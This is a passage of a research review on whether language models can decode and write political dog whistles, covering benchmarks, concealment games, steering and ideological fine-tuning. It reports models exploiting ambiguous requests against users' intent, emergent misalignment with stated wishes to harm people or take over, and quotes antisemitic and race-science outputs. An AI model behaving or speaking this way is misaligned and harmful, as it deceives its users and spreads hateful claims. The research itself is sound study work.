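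Models can judge speakers from other evidence, though. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models could reliably identify the politics of people on Reddit and Debate.org, even from posts that weren't openly political. Combining the predictions for several posts by the same person improved accuracy substantially. A model may therefore be able to recognise a political persona without knowing any of its code words.

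### Codes that nobody has listed

Extremist forums invent new vocabulary so quickly that it is hard to catalogue. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026) collected 19.4 million posts from two such forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. Sociologists who study these groups then labelled 3,050 candidate words from each forum as in-group language or not.

The best model, Llama 3.3, had an F1 score of 80.0 out of 100 on the Incels words and 64.4 on the Stormfront words. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged words that were correct) with recall (the share of correct words that the model flagged). Incels users build hundreds of words from a few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which makes these words easy to spot. Without them, the Incels score fell to 71.0.

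De Kock and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 to define words from both forums. It defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly when given only the word and an explanation of in-group language, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word. So a model can work out many codes from the way people use them.

Stormfront was harder, and the model defined at most 73.5% of its terms correctly. The forum relies more on acronyms and symbols, and a model can't work out what "KLASP" (a Ku Klux Klan motto) stands for from posts that never spell it out. Sample posts can also be misleading. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten of its sample posts were about real helicopters.

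Much of this vocabulary is jargon, and an outsider who reads "looksmaxx" can tell that they don't know the word. A good dog whistle looks like ordinary language to outsiders, so a model has to notice it before it can work out what it means. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) tested the noticing step by giving a system a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and asking it to find the rest.

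Their own system, EarShot, works in two steps:

1. It converts every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the posts closest to those that contain a known dog whistle.
2. It either asks a language model to list the dog whistles in those posts, or filters the posts for likely hits and extracts their keywords.

EarShot beat the older methods but still did badly on a measure that gives precision more weight than recall. Its best score was 23.3 out of 100, on a Reddit collection in which every post contained a dog whistle. It scored 5.7 on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 4.6 on Twitter, where most posts are harmless. One version found 60% of the missing terms on Twitter, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct.

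These figures probably understate what current models could do, because the language models in EarShot were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The scoring also counted a real coded term as an error if it wasn't on the reference list. The systems missed emoji, recent coinages, and phrases such as "Federal Reserve" that nearly everyone uses innocently.

A model that can search the web doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines Chinese internet terms that look harmless but have acquired an offensive or illicit meaning. "Failed art student", for example, alludes to Hitler. Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter, caught 5.9% of the toxic sentences. GPT-4o caught 55.8%, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash preview caught 91.8%.

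Cui and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to look up unfamiliar terms. Its detection rate rose from 62.1% to 92.9%, and from 52.4% to 94.1% on terms the original model hadn't known. But they had included a term in their list only if the first page of search results showed its toxic meaning, so the test left out the codes that best protect a speaker, which are those still known only to an in-group.

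### When a request contains the code

A user's request to a chatbot can also contain a dog whistle. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built DogBench, a benchmark that tests how models respond to such requests, in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* They wrote 50 templates, such as a request for a joke about a term or an editorial supporting it, and filled them with terms from the Mendelsohn glossary to make 11,150 prompts. For comparison, they put openly offensive words into the same templates.

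Ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Llama and Qwen, answered the prompts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. On average, 16.7% of the answers to coded prompts were harmful, compared with 3.8% of the answers to openly offensive ones. Every model gave harmful answers more often to the coded prompts.

The models may still have recognised the codes. A model that writes an editorial supporting "law and order" may not know that the phrase has a racial history, or it may be able to explain that history and write the editorial anyway because nothing in the request looks forbidden. In the first case the model needs more knowledge, while in the second it needs different training in how to use what it knows.

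DogBench doesn't separate these cases. Liu and colleagues gave the grader each term's hidden meaning but never scored whether the models that wrote the answers knew it. One of their templates asks the model to explain the term's "implicit meaning", but they graded those answers only for harm. Grading them for accuracy too would show whether harmful answers are more common when a model understands the term or when it doesn't.

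Liu and colleagues suggest that bigger models may do more harm because they are better at working out the hidden meaning, but this is a guess because they did not measure comprehension. The larger Llama model gave harmful answers more often than the smaller one (19.8% against 16.8%), but for Qwen the difference was less than one percentage point.

The size of the gap also depends on the grading. The list of coded terms includes "school choice", "cut taxes" and "public school". A grader who has just read the racist meaning of "school choice" could mark an editorial in favour of it as implicitly harmful, even though such editorials are ordinary political writing. Even when prompts asked the model to oppose a term, 13.5% of its answers were harmful. This may be partly because the list includes "affirmative action" and "multiculturalism", which people who speak in code usually attack.

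In Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the grades for the smaller Llama model, 16.5% of its answers to coded prompts were implicitly harmful and 0.3% were explicitly harmful. For openly offensive prompts, 5.8% of its answers were harmful. The higher rate for coded prompts therefore comes entirely from answers that would look harmless to a reader who didn't know the code. Some of these answers may be dog whistles themselves, while others may just be opinions about schools and taxes. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 92.6% of a sample of 500 answers, which supports the grades but can't show what the models understood.

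DogBench better supports the narrower claim that models cooperate more readily when a sentence contains a coded term than when the same sentence contains an openly offensive one. An operator might therefore meet little resistance in getting a model to write coded material, whether or not the model understood the code.

### Newer models

All published scores on political dog whistles appear to come from models released in 2025 or earlier. DogBench came out in July 2026 but tested no models released that year, and *IYKYK* tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

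The closest test of 2026 models concerns a different kind of code, in which writers disguise sensitive words with emoji, altered spellings or euphemisms, often to get past moderation software. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky, many of which contained such disguised words. The models correctly judged whether a post was coded in 79% to 82% of cases, but found only 48% to 62% of the coded expressions. When the prompt described ways of disguising words, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the expressions instead of 48%, but also raised more false alarms.

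These models missed many codes, even though a row of emoji or a misspelling is visibly odd. "Inner city" looks ordinary, which could make it harder to notice, although decades of newspaper discussion of the phrase could help models recognise it. Only a test of current models on political dog whistles would settle this.

Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that a model can understand coded language. In most of these experiments, the model explained or labelled words that someone else had chosen. GPT-3 came closer to producing coded language when it listed dog whistles, but it was listing known terms rather than using them in a message. The DogBench models wrote speeches, jokes and stories, but the prompt supplied the coded term and often the side to take. Nobody checked whether in-group readers would have understood the coded meaning of these texts, or whether outsiders would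 have noticed it.

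## Whether models can write for two audiences at once

Testing a coded message requires one set of readers who should understand it and another who shouldn't. Several party games provide both. A player gives a hint that teammates have to recognise and an opponent has to miss, and the score shows whether it worked. These games test whether a model can write for two audiences at once, but they don't reveal its politics, because the secrets are words like "pizza" and "scarf".

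### The rules of The Chameleon

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had language models play a board game called The Chameleon, usually with four players:

1. All four see a category and a list of 16 words, one of which is the secret.
2. Three players, the insiders, learn the secret word. The fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. The insiders don't know which of the others is the chameleon.
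3. The players take turns to say a single word related to the secret. Each hears the words that came before.
4. Everyone votes on who the chameleon is.
5. If the vote picks the wrong player, the chameleon wins. If it picks the chameleon, the chameleon gets one guess at the secret and wins if the guess is right.

The insiders therefore have to catch the chameleon while keeping the secret from it. In a sample game, the secret was "industrial revolution", from a list of historical periods, and the players said "factory", "steam", "textiles" and "coal". Clues like these show that a player knows the secret, but they also reveal the secret to anyone who can read the list.

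A good clue resembles what McCready calls an identifying dog whistle, which lets insiders recognize the speaker as one of them while revealing very little to outsiders.

### Why both extremes lose

Karabag and colleagues calculated how often insiders could win if they agreed on a strategy beforehand and the chameleon knew the strategy but not the secret. D(w) is the probability distribution over an insider's possible clues when the secret is w.

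A concealing strategy keeps D(w) nearly the same for every secret. Formally, the KL divergence between any two of these distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most a small number α. The chameleon learns almost nothing from such clues, but it can easily imitate them, so the insiders can't tell who it is. With N players and K words on the list, the insiders' chance of winning is at most

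1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K).

When α is zero, this is just 1/N, the chance of picking the chameleon at random.

A revealing strategy gives every secret its own recognisable pattern of clues. Insiders can use the pattern to spot one another, but the chameleon can also compare the clues with each word on the list to guess the secret. Every extra insider adds another clue, so the insiders' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

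As a baseline, suppose the insiders conceal the secret completely by giving meaningless clues, then all vote for player one. In a four-player game, player one is the chameleon a quarter of the time. When caught, the chameleon has to guess the secret blindly from 16 words and is wrong 15 times out of 16. The insiders therefore win 1/4 × 15/16 = 15/64 of their games, or about 23%.

Insiders can do better with a strategy between the extremes. Each clue rules out a few words on the list and leaves the rest equally likely. An insider never rules out the secret word, but the chameleon may do so by accident and give itself away. With N players and a list of l × (N + 1) words, insiders win at least (ln(N + 1) + 0.4)/N × (l − 1)/l of games, or about a third for four players and 15 words. Strangers couldn't improvise this strategy, because the players must agree beforehand on which set of words each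 clue stands for. Still, it shows that insiders could do much better than 23%.

### How the models played

Six models played about 100 games each, with copies of the same model in all four seats.

| Model | Insiders caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the secret | Insiders won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
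| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

All six models did much better than chance at catching the chameleon, so their clues helped insiders recognize each other. But they won less often than players who ignored the secret word. GPT-5's insiders caught the chameleon in 64% of games, then lost all of those games when the chameleon guessed the word.

The table overstates the weaker models' ability, because they are also weak at playing the chameleon. When GPT-5 played the chameleon against every model, Qwen3's insiders won only 2% of games, and no model's insiders won more than 6%.

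The first clue was usually enough to reveal the secret. A GPT-4.1 chameleon that saw only the first insider's word named the secret about 85% of the time, and seeing all three words raised this to about 95%. Karabag and colleagues also guessed without a language model, by counting how often each clue appeared with each listed word on web pages. With one clue from GPT-4o, this method found the secret about 40% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The models had evidently chosen very common associations. For "Machu Picchu", Llama's insiders said "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru".

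Later clues gave away less. The researchers suggest that models may detect the earlier mistake and adapt. A simpler explanation is that the first player may have already used the most obvious association.

### Telling a model to conceal, and steering it

Perhaps the models could conceal information but didn't do so unless told to. To test this, Karabag and colleagues told insiders to aim for 1 on a scale from 1 (very cryptic) to 10 (highly revealing). The instruction made little difference to the results.

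They then tried activation steering on the two models whose weights were public. In the middle layers of both, the level of concealment in the instruction corresponded to a position along a single direction. The researchers steered along the difference between level 3 and level 9, without giving the model any instruction. Data from four games was enough to find the direction.

| Insiders | Caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the secret | Insiders won |
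|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| … told to be cryptic | 22% | 68% | 7% |
| … steered | 21% | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| … told to be cryptic | 40% | 68% | 13% |
| … steered | 41% | 56% | 18% |

Steering made the clues clearly harder to decode. Llama's insiders now hinted at "Machu Picchu" with "mountain", "fog" and "terrain". But they caught the chameleon in only 21% of games, no better than voting at random. Llama had moved from clues that were too obvious toward clues that were too vague for everyone, including its own side.

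Qwen3 is the more promising case, because its insiders still recognised one another while the chameleon guessed worse. Its win rate rose from 11% to 18%, but that is still below the 23% benchmark, and the rise could be luck over only about 100 games. Against a GPT-5 chameleon, steered Qwen3 won only 3% of games.

Karabag and colleagues conclude that the models have a hidden capacity for concealment that instructions don't bring out. Without instructions, Llama's internal states were near level 6 on the scale, so they suspect it aims for a balance and underestimates how much others can infer. The results support a narrower conclusion, that models have an internal setting for vagueness, because writing for two audiences also requires choosing what to be vague about and with whom. Researchers use the same technique to push models toward political views, but adding a push toward vagueness might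 hide those views from sympathisers too.

### Do newer models still give the secret away?

In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested this ability in models from early 2026, using a single message. The model sees a list of up to 12 words, one of them secret, and writes a hint of at most five words. An ally who knows the secret has to pick the hint out of a set that includes five decoys not based on knowledge of the secret. An outsider sees the hint and the list, and tries to name the secret. For the secret "hat", a good hint is "rabbit", which makes sense to someone thinking of a magician's hat but doesn't make the secret obvious.

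The score for a hint is U × (1 − L). U measures how well the ally recognises the hint and L measures how well the outsider decodes it, each on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages multiplied by 100.

| Who wrote the hints | Ally recognised them (U) | Outsider decoded them (L) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Nobody: a synonym of the category name | 31 | 8 | 28 |
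| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |

These models still have this weakness. As in The Chameleon, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost to a strategy that ignores the secret, here by rewording the category. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in the opposite way, giving hints so obscure that its allies barely recognised them. Gemma, a much smaller model, did best of the nine.

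Reasoning before answering barely raised GPT-5.4's score, because outsiders' understanding rose almost as much (from 50 to 68) as allies' did (from 63 to 84). A different method worked better for Gemma, which wrote a hint and then a hint at that hint. This cut outsiders' success from 59 to 26 and raised the score to 41.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the gap. The prompt instructed models to hint strongly at the secret, which may have made their hints too obvious. Older language models also played the ally and the outsider, though people who did the same tasks agreed with 89% of the ally's choices and 67% of the outsider's. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

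Models can reveal even more in open conversation. *SocialGym* (2026) adds a discussion to The Chameleon, during which insiders often said the secret word outright. Among games in which nobody had already used the word as a clue, this happened in 68% with GPT-5-mini and 96% with GPT-4o.

Results from a related game, Decrypto, suggest a reason. Two teammates share four secret keywords and exchange hints about them while an eavesdropper listens. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) found that model teams lost heavily to the eavesdropper, whereas people new to the game won a third of the time even against the strongest model eavesdroppers.

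The researchers then asked the model giving the hints to predict what the eavesdropper would guess. Every model except Llama predicted that she would crack nearly every code, but she cracked about 52%. The models predicted this even in the first round, when she could only guess at random, and even when the prompt stressed that she didn't have the keywords. They apparently failed to set aside their own access to the keywords. They also kept giving hints that they predicted she would decode.

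These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a more recent study that also uses The Chameleon, likewise blames broken links between what models observe, believe and do.

### Where the comparison with dog whistles breaks down

A dog whistle is much easier to hide than a clue. A chameleon knows that there is a secret and is trying to pick it out from a list of 16 candidates, while most people who heard George W. Bush say "wonder-working power" had no idea that there was anything to decode. If an alert outsider can decode a hint 85% of the time, like the GPT-4.1 chameleon, but only one outsider in 20 is alert, then only about 4% of outsiders will understand it. However, politics also has people whose job is to decode such hints, and a single journalist can explain one to everyone else.

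The outsider in Undercover, another party game, is closer to an ordinary voter. Under the rules described in *GIFT* (2026), most players share one word and the outsider has a different but related one. A vague clue can fit both words, so the outsider can easily interpret it using their own word, much as most people can easily interpret "cosmopolitan" in a way that makes sense to them.

Dog whistles also rely on knowledge that the in-group shares and outsiders lack, such as familiarity with a hymn. The insiders in The Chameleon share only the secret itself. If the secret is Peru, the clue "Machu Picchu" can give it away because everyone at the table knows the connection. A game in which outsiders know less should therefore be easier for the insiders.

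*Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models can write for two audiences at once. In Spyfall, insiders who know a secret, such as a place or a dish, question one another in front of a spy who doesn't know it. Across 9,000 games, Gemini 2.5 insiders never named the secret outright, though a small Llama model did so in up to 37% of games, depending on the language. Spies who made a guess were right 67% of the time when the secret was a generic place and the game was in English, but only 24% of the time when it was an Egyptian dish and the game was in Egyptian Arabic. The spies' ignorance protected the secret, but the insiders weren't always being skillful. Some didn't know the local foods either and misled the spy by describing them wrongly.

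Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested shared knowledge more directly, with a game modelled on Dixit. A storyteller gives a clue to a picture card and scores only if some but not all of the other players identify the card. Most clues were too easy. All the other players understood 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's clues and 75% of GPT-5's. For a picture of a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department", a pun that makes the card easy to identify.

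The researchers then gave two of the four players the same set of stories and told them they shared it. The proportion of overly obvious clues fell by 30% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini, for example, hinted at a picture of a turkey by mentioning a story with a Thanksgiving dinner. This is the best evidence that a model can aim a message at one reader without another understanding it, but it's limited, because these models got only about half the maximum score. They often mentioned a story and described the picture as well, so outsiders could guess the picture without knowing the story.

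Models did less well when nobody told them who else knew the stories. GPT-5 used the stories in 93% of its clues when it was told and in 20% when it wasn't. Gemini still used them in 83% of its clues, but its written reasoning almost never showed that it had realised another player knew them too. The stories had simply influenced what it wrote. A model trained on a political group's writing might likewise use that group's references in its answers without planning to reach the group.

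People seem to draw on shared knowledge more readily than models do. *Can They Dixit?* (2025) reports that models tend to write detailed, literal clues about a picture, while people write shorter ones that refer to things outside it. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) also finds that people use cultural references while models describe the picture.

Ahuja and colleagues also asked models to write whole stories with a meaning that only some readers would understand. This is closer to political writing than giving a one-word clue is, and the best models succeeded only 22% of the time. A political code might be easier, because a model can borrow a phrase that people have already tested on both audiences instead of inventing one.

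The games don't test deniability. A chameleon wins by guessing the secret, and an insider can't reverse that by denying that "Whopper" had anything to do with Burger King. Camp points out that a speaker can still deny an insinuation after the listener has understood it. A model that is bad at keeping secrets might therefore still be good at deniable speech, if it can write sentences with two readings and keep both plausible.

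### Ambiguity in ordinary language

Models can find a second reading of a request when it serves their goal. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many of their possessions as they could but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of those possessions. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it what the user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one, so it had understood the request and chosen the reading that suited its goal.

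In a harder version, the models played a card game with rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". One reading earned them more points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited this ambiguity more often than any other model, but far from every time.

This skill is relevant because speakers also choose a convenient literal meaning when they retreat to the literal sense of what they said. But the user had supplied the ambiguity, and the models didn't have to write it themselves or hide what they were doing. In one example, Llama wrote that it "would interpret 'some' as the smallest possible quantity", which a speaker who wanted deniability would not admit. The models that exploited loopholes also did so whether the item was cheap or valuable, and the models' behavior did not change consistently when a boss rather than a subordinate was asking. People do adjust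 to who is asking, and coded speech depends on that adjustment.

Language models may tend not to keep two readings open. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) described 24 ambiguous social situations to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason. Only 9 of the 72 replies preserved the uncertainty. The other 63 used words like "maybe" but were still built around one interpretation.

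The study is small and used models available in March 2025. One person coded the replies by a strict standard, counting advice that assumed a particular interpretation as settling the matter. The models were also interpreting other people's behaviour for a user who wanted an answer, which is different from concealing a view of their own. Still, the result suggests that a model needs more than a few qualifiers to be strategically ambiguous, since its hedged answers usually favour one interpretation.

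Another indirect technique is presupposition, in which a sentence takes a claim for granted. When Giorgia Meloni, now Italy's prime minister, told a crowd "We'll smash the Euromonster", she announced a plan and took for granted that a monster existed. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) compares eight speeches by Meloni, Elly Schlein, Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen with eight that ChatGPT-4 wrote in their names in February 2024.

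ChatGPT used presuppositions with loaded or questionable content more often than the politicians did, but in a more formulaic way. It relied on verbs such as "defend", "protect" and "build" in stock phrases, and changed the details to suit the speaker. In the speeches it wrote, Le Pen wanted to build a Europe that listens to its peoples, and Schlein wanted to build a fairer and more humane one. Six such verbs appeared 17 times in its speeches for Schlein and twice in her own speeches. The politicians often used presuppositions to attack their opponents, whereas ChatGPT mostly used them to express a general stance.

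So a model can fill a political speech with claims it never directly asserts. But these presuppositions don't divide the audience, because supporters and opponents can both see what the speaker takes for granted. The sample was also only 16 short texts, and ChatGPT had the opening lines of each real speech to imitate. Garassino and colleagues think the differences are hard to spot just by reading, but they counted features of the texts and didn't test what readers noticed or believed.

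## What fine-tuning toward an ideology produces

Fine-tuning experiments involve political views, which the party games do not. The experiments show whether a model that has learned a viewpoint on one subject applies it to others, and some of the published answers show how openly the models state their views.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, like those a company might use to adapt a model to its business. The answers contained no slurs or conspiracy theories, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation check. Yet the trained models leaned left or right on subjects the data never mentioned, and some repeated antisemitic claims or defended political violence.

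### The training data

For the main experiment, Graham and colleagues wrote 200 technical questions about economics. Claude Opus 4 answered each one three times, as a right-leaning economist, a left-leaning economist and a balanced textbook. Its instructions were to avoid political parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moralistic language about fairness or freedom.

One question was about what to tax. The right-leaning answer was to tax consumption, which avoids taxing savings twice, and the left-leaning answer was a progressive system that taxes capital gains and wealth. Either answer could appear in an economics journal. The models were fine-tuned only on the questions and answers, not on the instructions describing each viewpoint.

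Another set had 100 casual questions about music. One version of the answers preferred country, and the other preferred pop, indie and hip-hop. In the first version, the answer to a question about choosing between country and hip-hop was "Country every time." Neither version mentioned a party or a policy.

A third set had about 50 answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant who favours diversity programmes. It is less innocuous because some of its questions are about pronouns and the rate at which women leave a company.

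### How far the lean spread

To measure the effect, the researchers asked the models questions on many subjects, and another copy of GPT-4.1 rated the political lean of each answer from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). The shift score is

mean lean after training − mean lean before training,

so a negative score is a move to the right. Before training, for example, GPT-4.1's answers about criminal justice averaged about 0.65. After training on right-leaning economics they averaged about 0.33, a shift of −0.32.

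| Subject of the question | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Hobbies and practical skills | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

The last row is a control, with questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Its score barely changed, so training had not simply made every answer sound political. The judge was instructed to look for implicit signals such as framing and emphasis, so an answer can score as right-leaning without mentioning politics.

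GPT-4.1 was judging models from its own family, but judges from other families found nearly the same pattern of shifts (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99). Questionnaires written by people also gave consistent results. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters to parties, the original GPT-4.1's answers were closest to the Greens' positions. The answers from the model trained on country-music preferences were closest to those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, and matched 89% of its positions.

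The balanced economics model also moved to the right. Its average shift over ten political and cultural subjects was −0.05, compared with −0.20 for the right-leaning model. On the Political Compass, a popular online test, it finished slightly to the right of the right-leaning model on economic questions. Graham and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 starts out on the left, so even training on neutral economics may pull it toward the centre. Comparing the two trained models is therefore a fairer way to measure the effect of the right-leaning content than comparing the right-leaning model with the original.

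The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning did more than examples in a prompt. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers in its system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, the right-leaning examples moved it almost as far as fine-tuning did (−0.21 against −0.26). But on the ten other subjects, the prompted model's average shift was only −0.01, against about −0.20 for the fine-tuned one.

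The difference was much smaller on the left, with average shifts of about +0.15 from prompting and +0.20 from fine-tuning. So the evidence that fine-tuning spreads a viewpoint much further than examples do comes mostly from the right-leaning models. Prompting may be enough to bring out left-leaning answers from GPT-4.1, but moving it to the right on unrelated subjects took fine-tuning.

Human-written training data had a similar effect. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned one model on explanatory pages from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and another on pages from two left-leaning think tanks. The average shift was −0.07 for the first model and +0.11 for the second. These pages were openly about policy, so this is weaker evidence of spread, but it shows that the effect doesn't depend on answers written by Claude.

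### Extreme answers

The researchers then asked 85 questions designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, on subjects such as race science and white nationalism, and 85 designed to draw out extreme left-wing views. Many of these questions were leading. The judge's extremity scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Right-wing questions | Left-wing questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
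| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country-music preferences | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop and hip-hop preferences | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The country-music model scored 0.65 on the right-wing questions, far above every other political model and more than twice its own score on the left-wing questions.

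The rise from 0.09 to 0.28 for right-leaning economics is much harder to interpret, because training on balanced economics or a preference for hip-hop produced the same score. The right-leaning model also gave more extreme answers to the left-wing questions. Any of this training may have weakened GPT-4.1's general resistance to leading questions. A second run with more samples separated the models better, with right-leaning economics at 0.40, balanced economics at 0.29 and the original model at 0.14. The right-leaning content therefore probably adds something to the general effect.

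These averages don't measure how often a model gave an extreme answer. Graham and colleagues state on their conference poster that one model did so "28% of the time", but in the paper 0.28 is a mean score. For the think-tank models, the share of answers scoring at least 0.7 on the extreme-views questions was 24.7% for the right-leaning model and 5.1% for the left-leaning one, up from 0.4% for the original GPT-4.1.

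The scale also doesn't measure deniability. The judge rated how firmly an answer resisted extreme content, and the researchers reversed that rating to get extremity. The judge's instructions put neutral, unclear or deflecting answers around 0.5, the middle of the scale, along with unexplained refusals. A skilful insinuation could therefore get the same score as "I'd rather not discuss that." The study measured lean and extremity, but not whether outsiders would miss the position or sympathisers would recognise it.

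### Four answers, from guarded to blunt

The published answers give some idea of how explicit the models were, but Graham and colleagues chose them as examples of extreme output and didn't count how many answers were guarded.

When prompted with "What do you think about Black people?", the right-leaning economics model responded that the remaining disparities mostly reflect "differences in acquired skills and preferences" rather than continuing discrimination. The question was a non-leading request for an opinion of people, but the response was an explanation of inequality, so the reader has to infer what it implies about Black people.

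A reader who already thinks that Black Americans lack a work ethic can take "preferences" to mean that they prefer not to work. Another reader can take "acquired skills" to mean schooling and "preferences" to mean choice of occupation. The second reading is reasonable, so by Camp's standard a speaker could deny the insult. But the speaker couldn't deny having played down discrimination, because the answer does that explicitly. There may also have been no insult to hide, since a model that had only learned to talk like an economist might write the same sentence.

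The same model, asked about Asian people, referred to "group differences in behavioral traits with substantial heritability" and added that changing people's environment does little to equalise outcomes. The tone is just as academic, but this answer states outright the controversial claim that groups differ by inheritance. Technical vocabulary can make such a claim sound respectable, but it doesn't make this one deniable, because the answer has hardly any innocent literal meaning to fall back on.

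Another model was trained on the opinions of a classical-music snob. When a user asked it to explain the great replacement theory, which holds that elites are replacing white populations with immigrants, it offered the version held by "the people who think about it most seriously", as opposed to a "cartoon villain version". The quoted passage doesn't state that the theory is true, but it presupposes that serious people believe it. A person who wrote this could claim to be only explaining the theory, as asked. Of the published answers, this is probably the closest to insinuation.

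The country-music model's ideology extended far beyond music, and the model expressed it openly in its first answer. When asked what it thought about Jewish people, it answered that they were 2% of the country and 40% of Congress (the second figure is false), and that "The power they're accused of having is the power they actually have." Critics suspected that the same belief lay behind Hawley's use of "cosmopolitan".

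### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Graham and colleagues say the cause of the effect is still unknown. They suspect that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would.

This is also the central claim of the persona selection model, an account of fine-tuning by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They suggest asking what sort of character would give the answer in a given training example. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character, including in ways the example doesn't show.

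They use this to explain two findings by Betley and colleagues. In the first, known as emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who plants security holes in other people's software is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code favours a malicious character. In the second, called weird generalisation, a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to say that the United States has 38 states, apparently because the old names had made it answer as someone living in the nineteenth century.

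The first finding has held up well in other models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four of them. GPT-4.1's score for aligned answers to open-ended questions fell from 93 to 42 out of 100. When trained on secure code instead, it scored 94.

The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend more on what an answer implies about the speaker than on the answer itself. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same insecure code no longer produces a broadly misaligned model if the user's prompt explicitly asks for such code. Writing insecure code on request is following instructions, so it is no longer evidence of malice. They compare such training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

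One version of the account treats training as an application of Bayes' rule. The probability of a character *c* after training is proportional to

P(*c*) × P(answer 1 | *c*) × P(answer 2 | *c*) × …

Suppose a conservative character is 1.5 times as likely as a progressive one to choose country music when asked. One such answer is weak evidence, but ten multiply the odds that the character is conservative by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An informed listener who counts a speaker's code words makes the same calculation. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong because fine-tuned models also differ from pretrained ones in ways it doesn't predict.

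The calculation suggests one reason musical taste could have such a large effect. Real conservatives sometimes like hip-hop, so a hundred answers with no such exceptions may fit a stereotype better than they fit any actual person. The model may then produce the rest of the stereotype. But the music and economics sets also differed in style, so this is only one possible explanation.

The trained models' behaviour suggests that they learned a character rather than a list of opinions. Graham and colleagues noticed that their right-leaning economics model would engage with race science if a question presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. The classical-music model attacked transgender identity in its professorial voice but moved slightly to the left on the environment. Imitating an economist or a snobbish professor might produce these combinations, but a uniform shift to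 the right would not. However, the researchers noticed these patterns by reading outputs and didn't score them.

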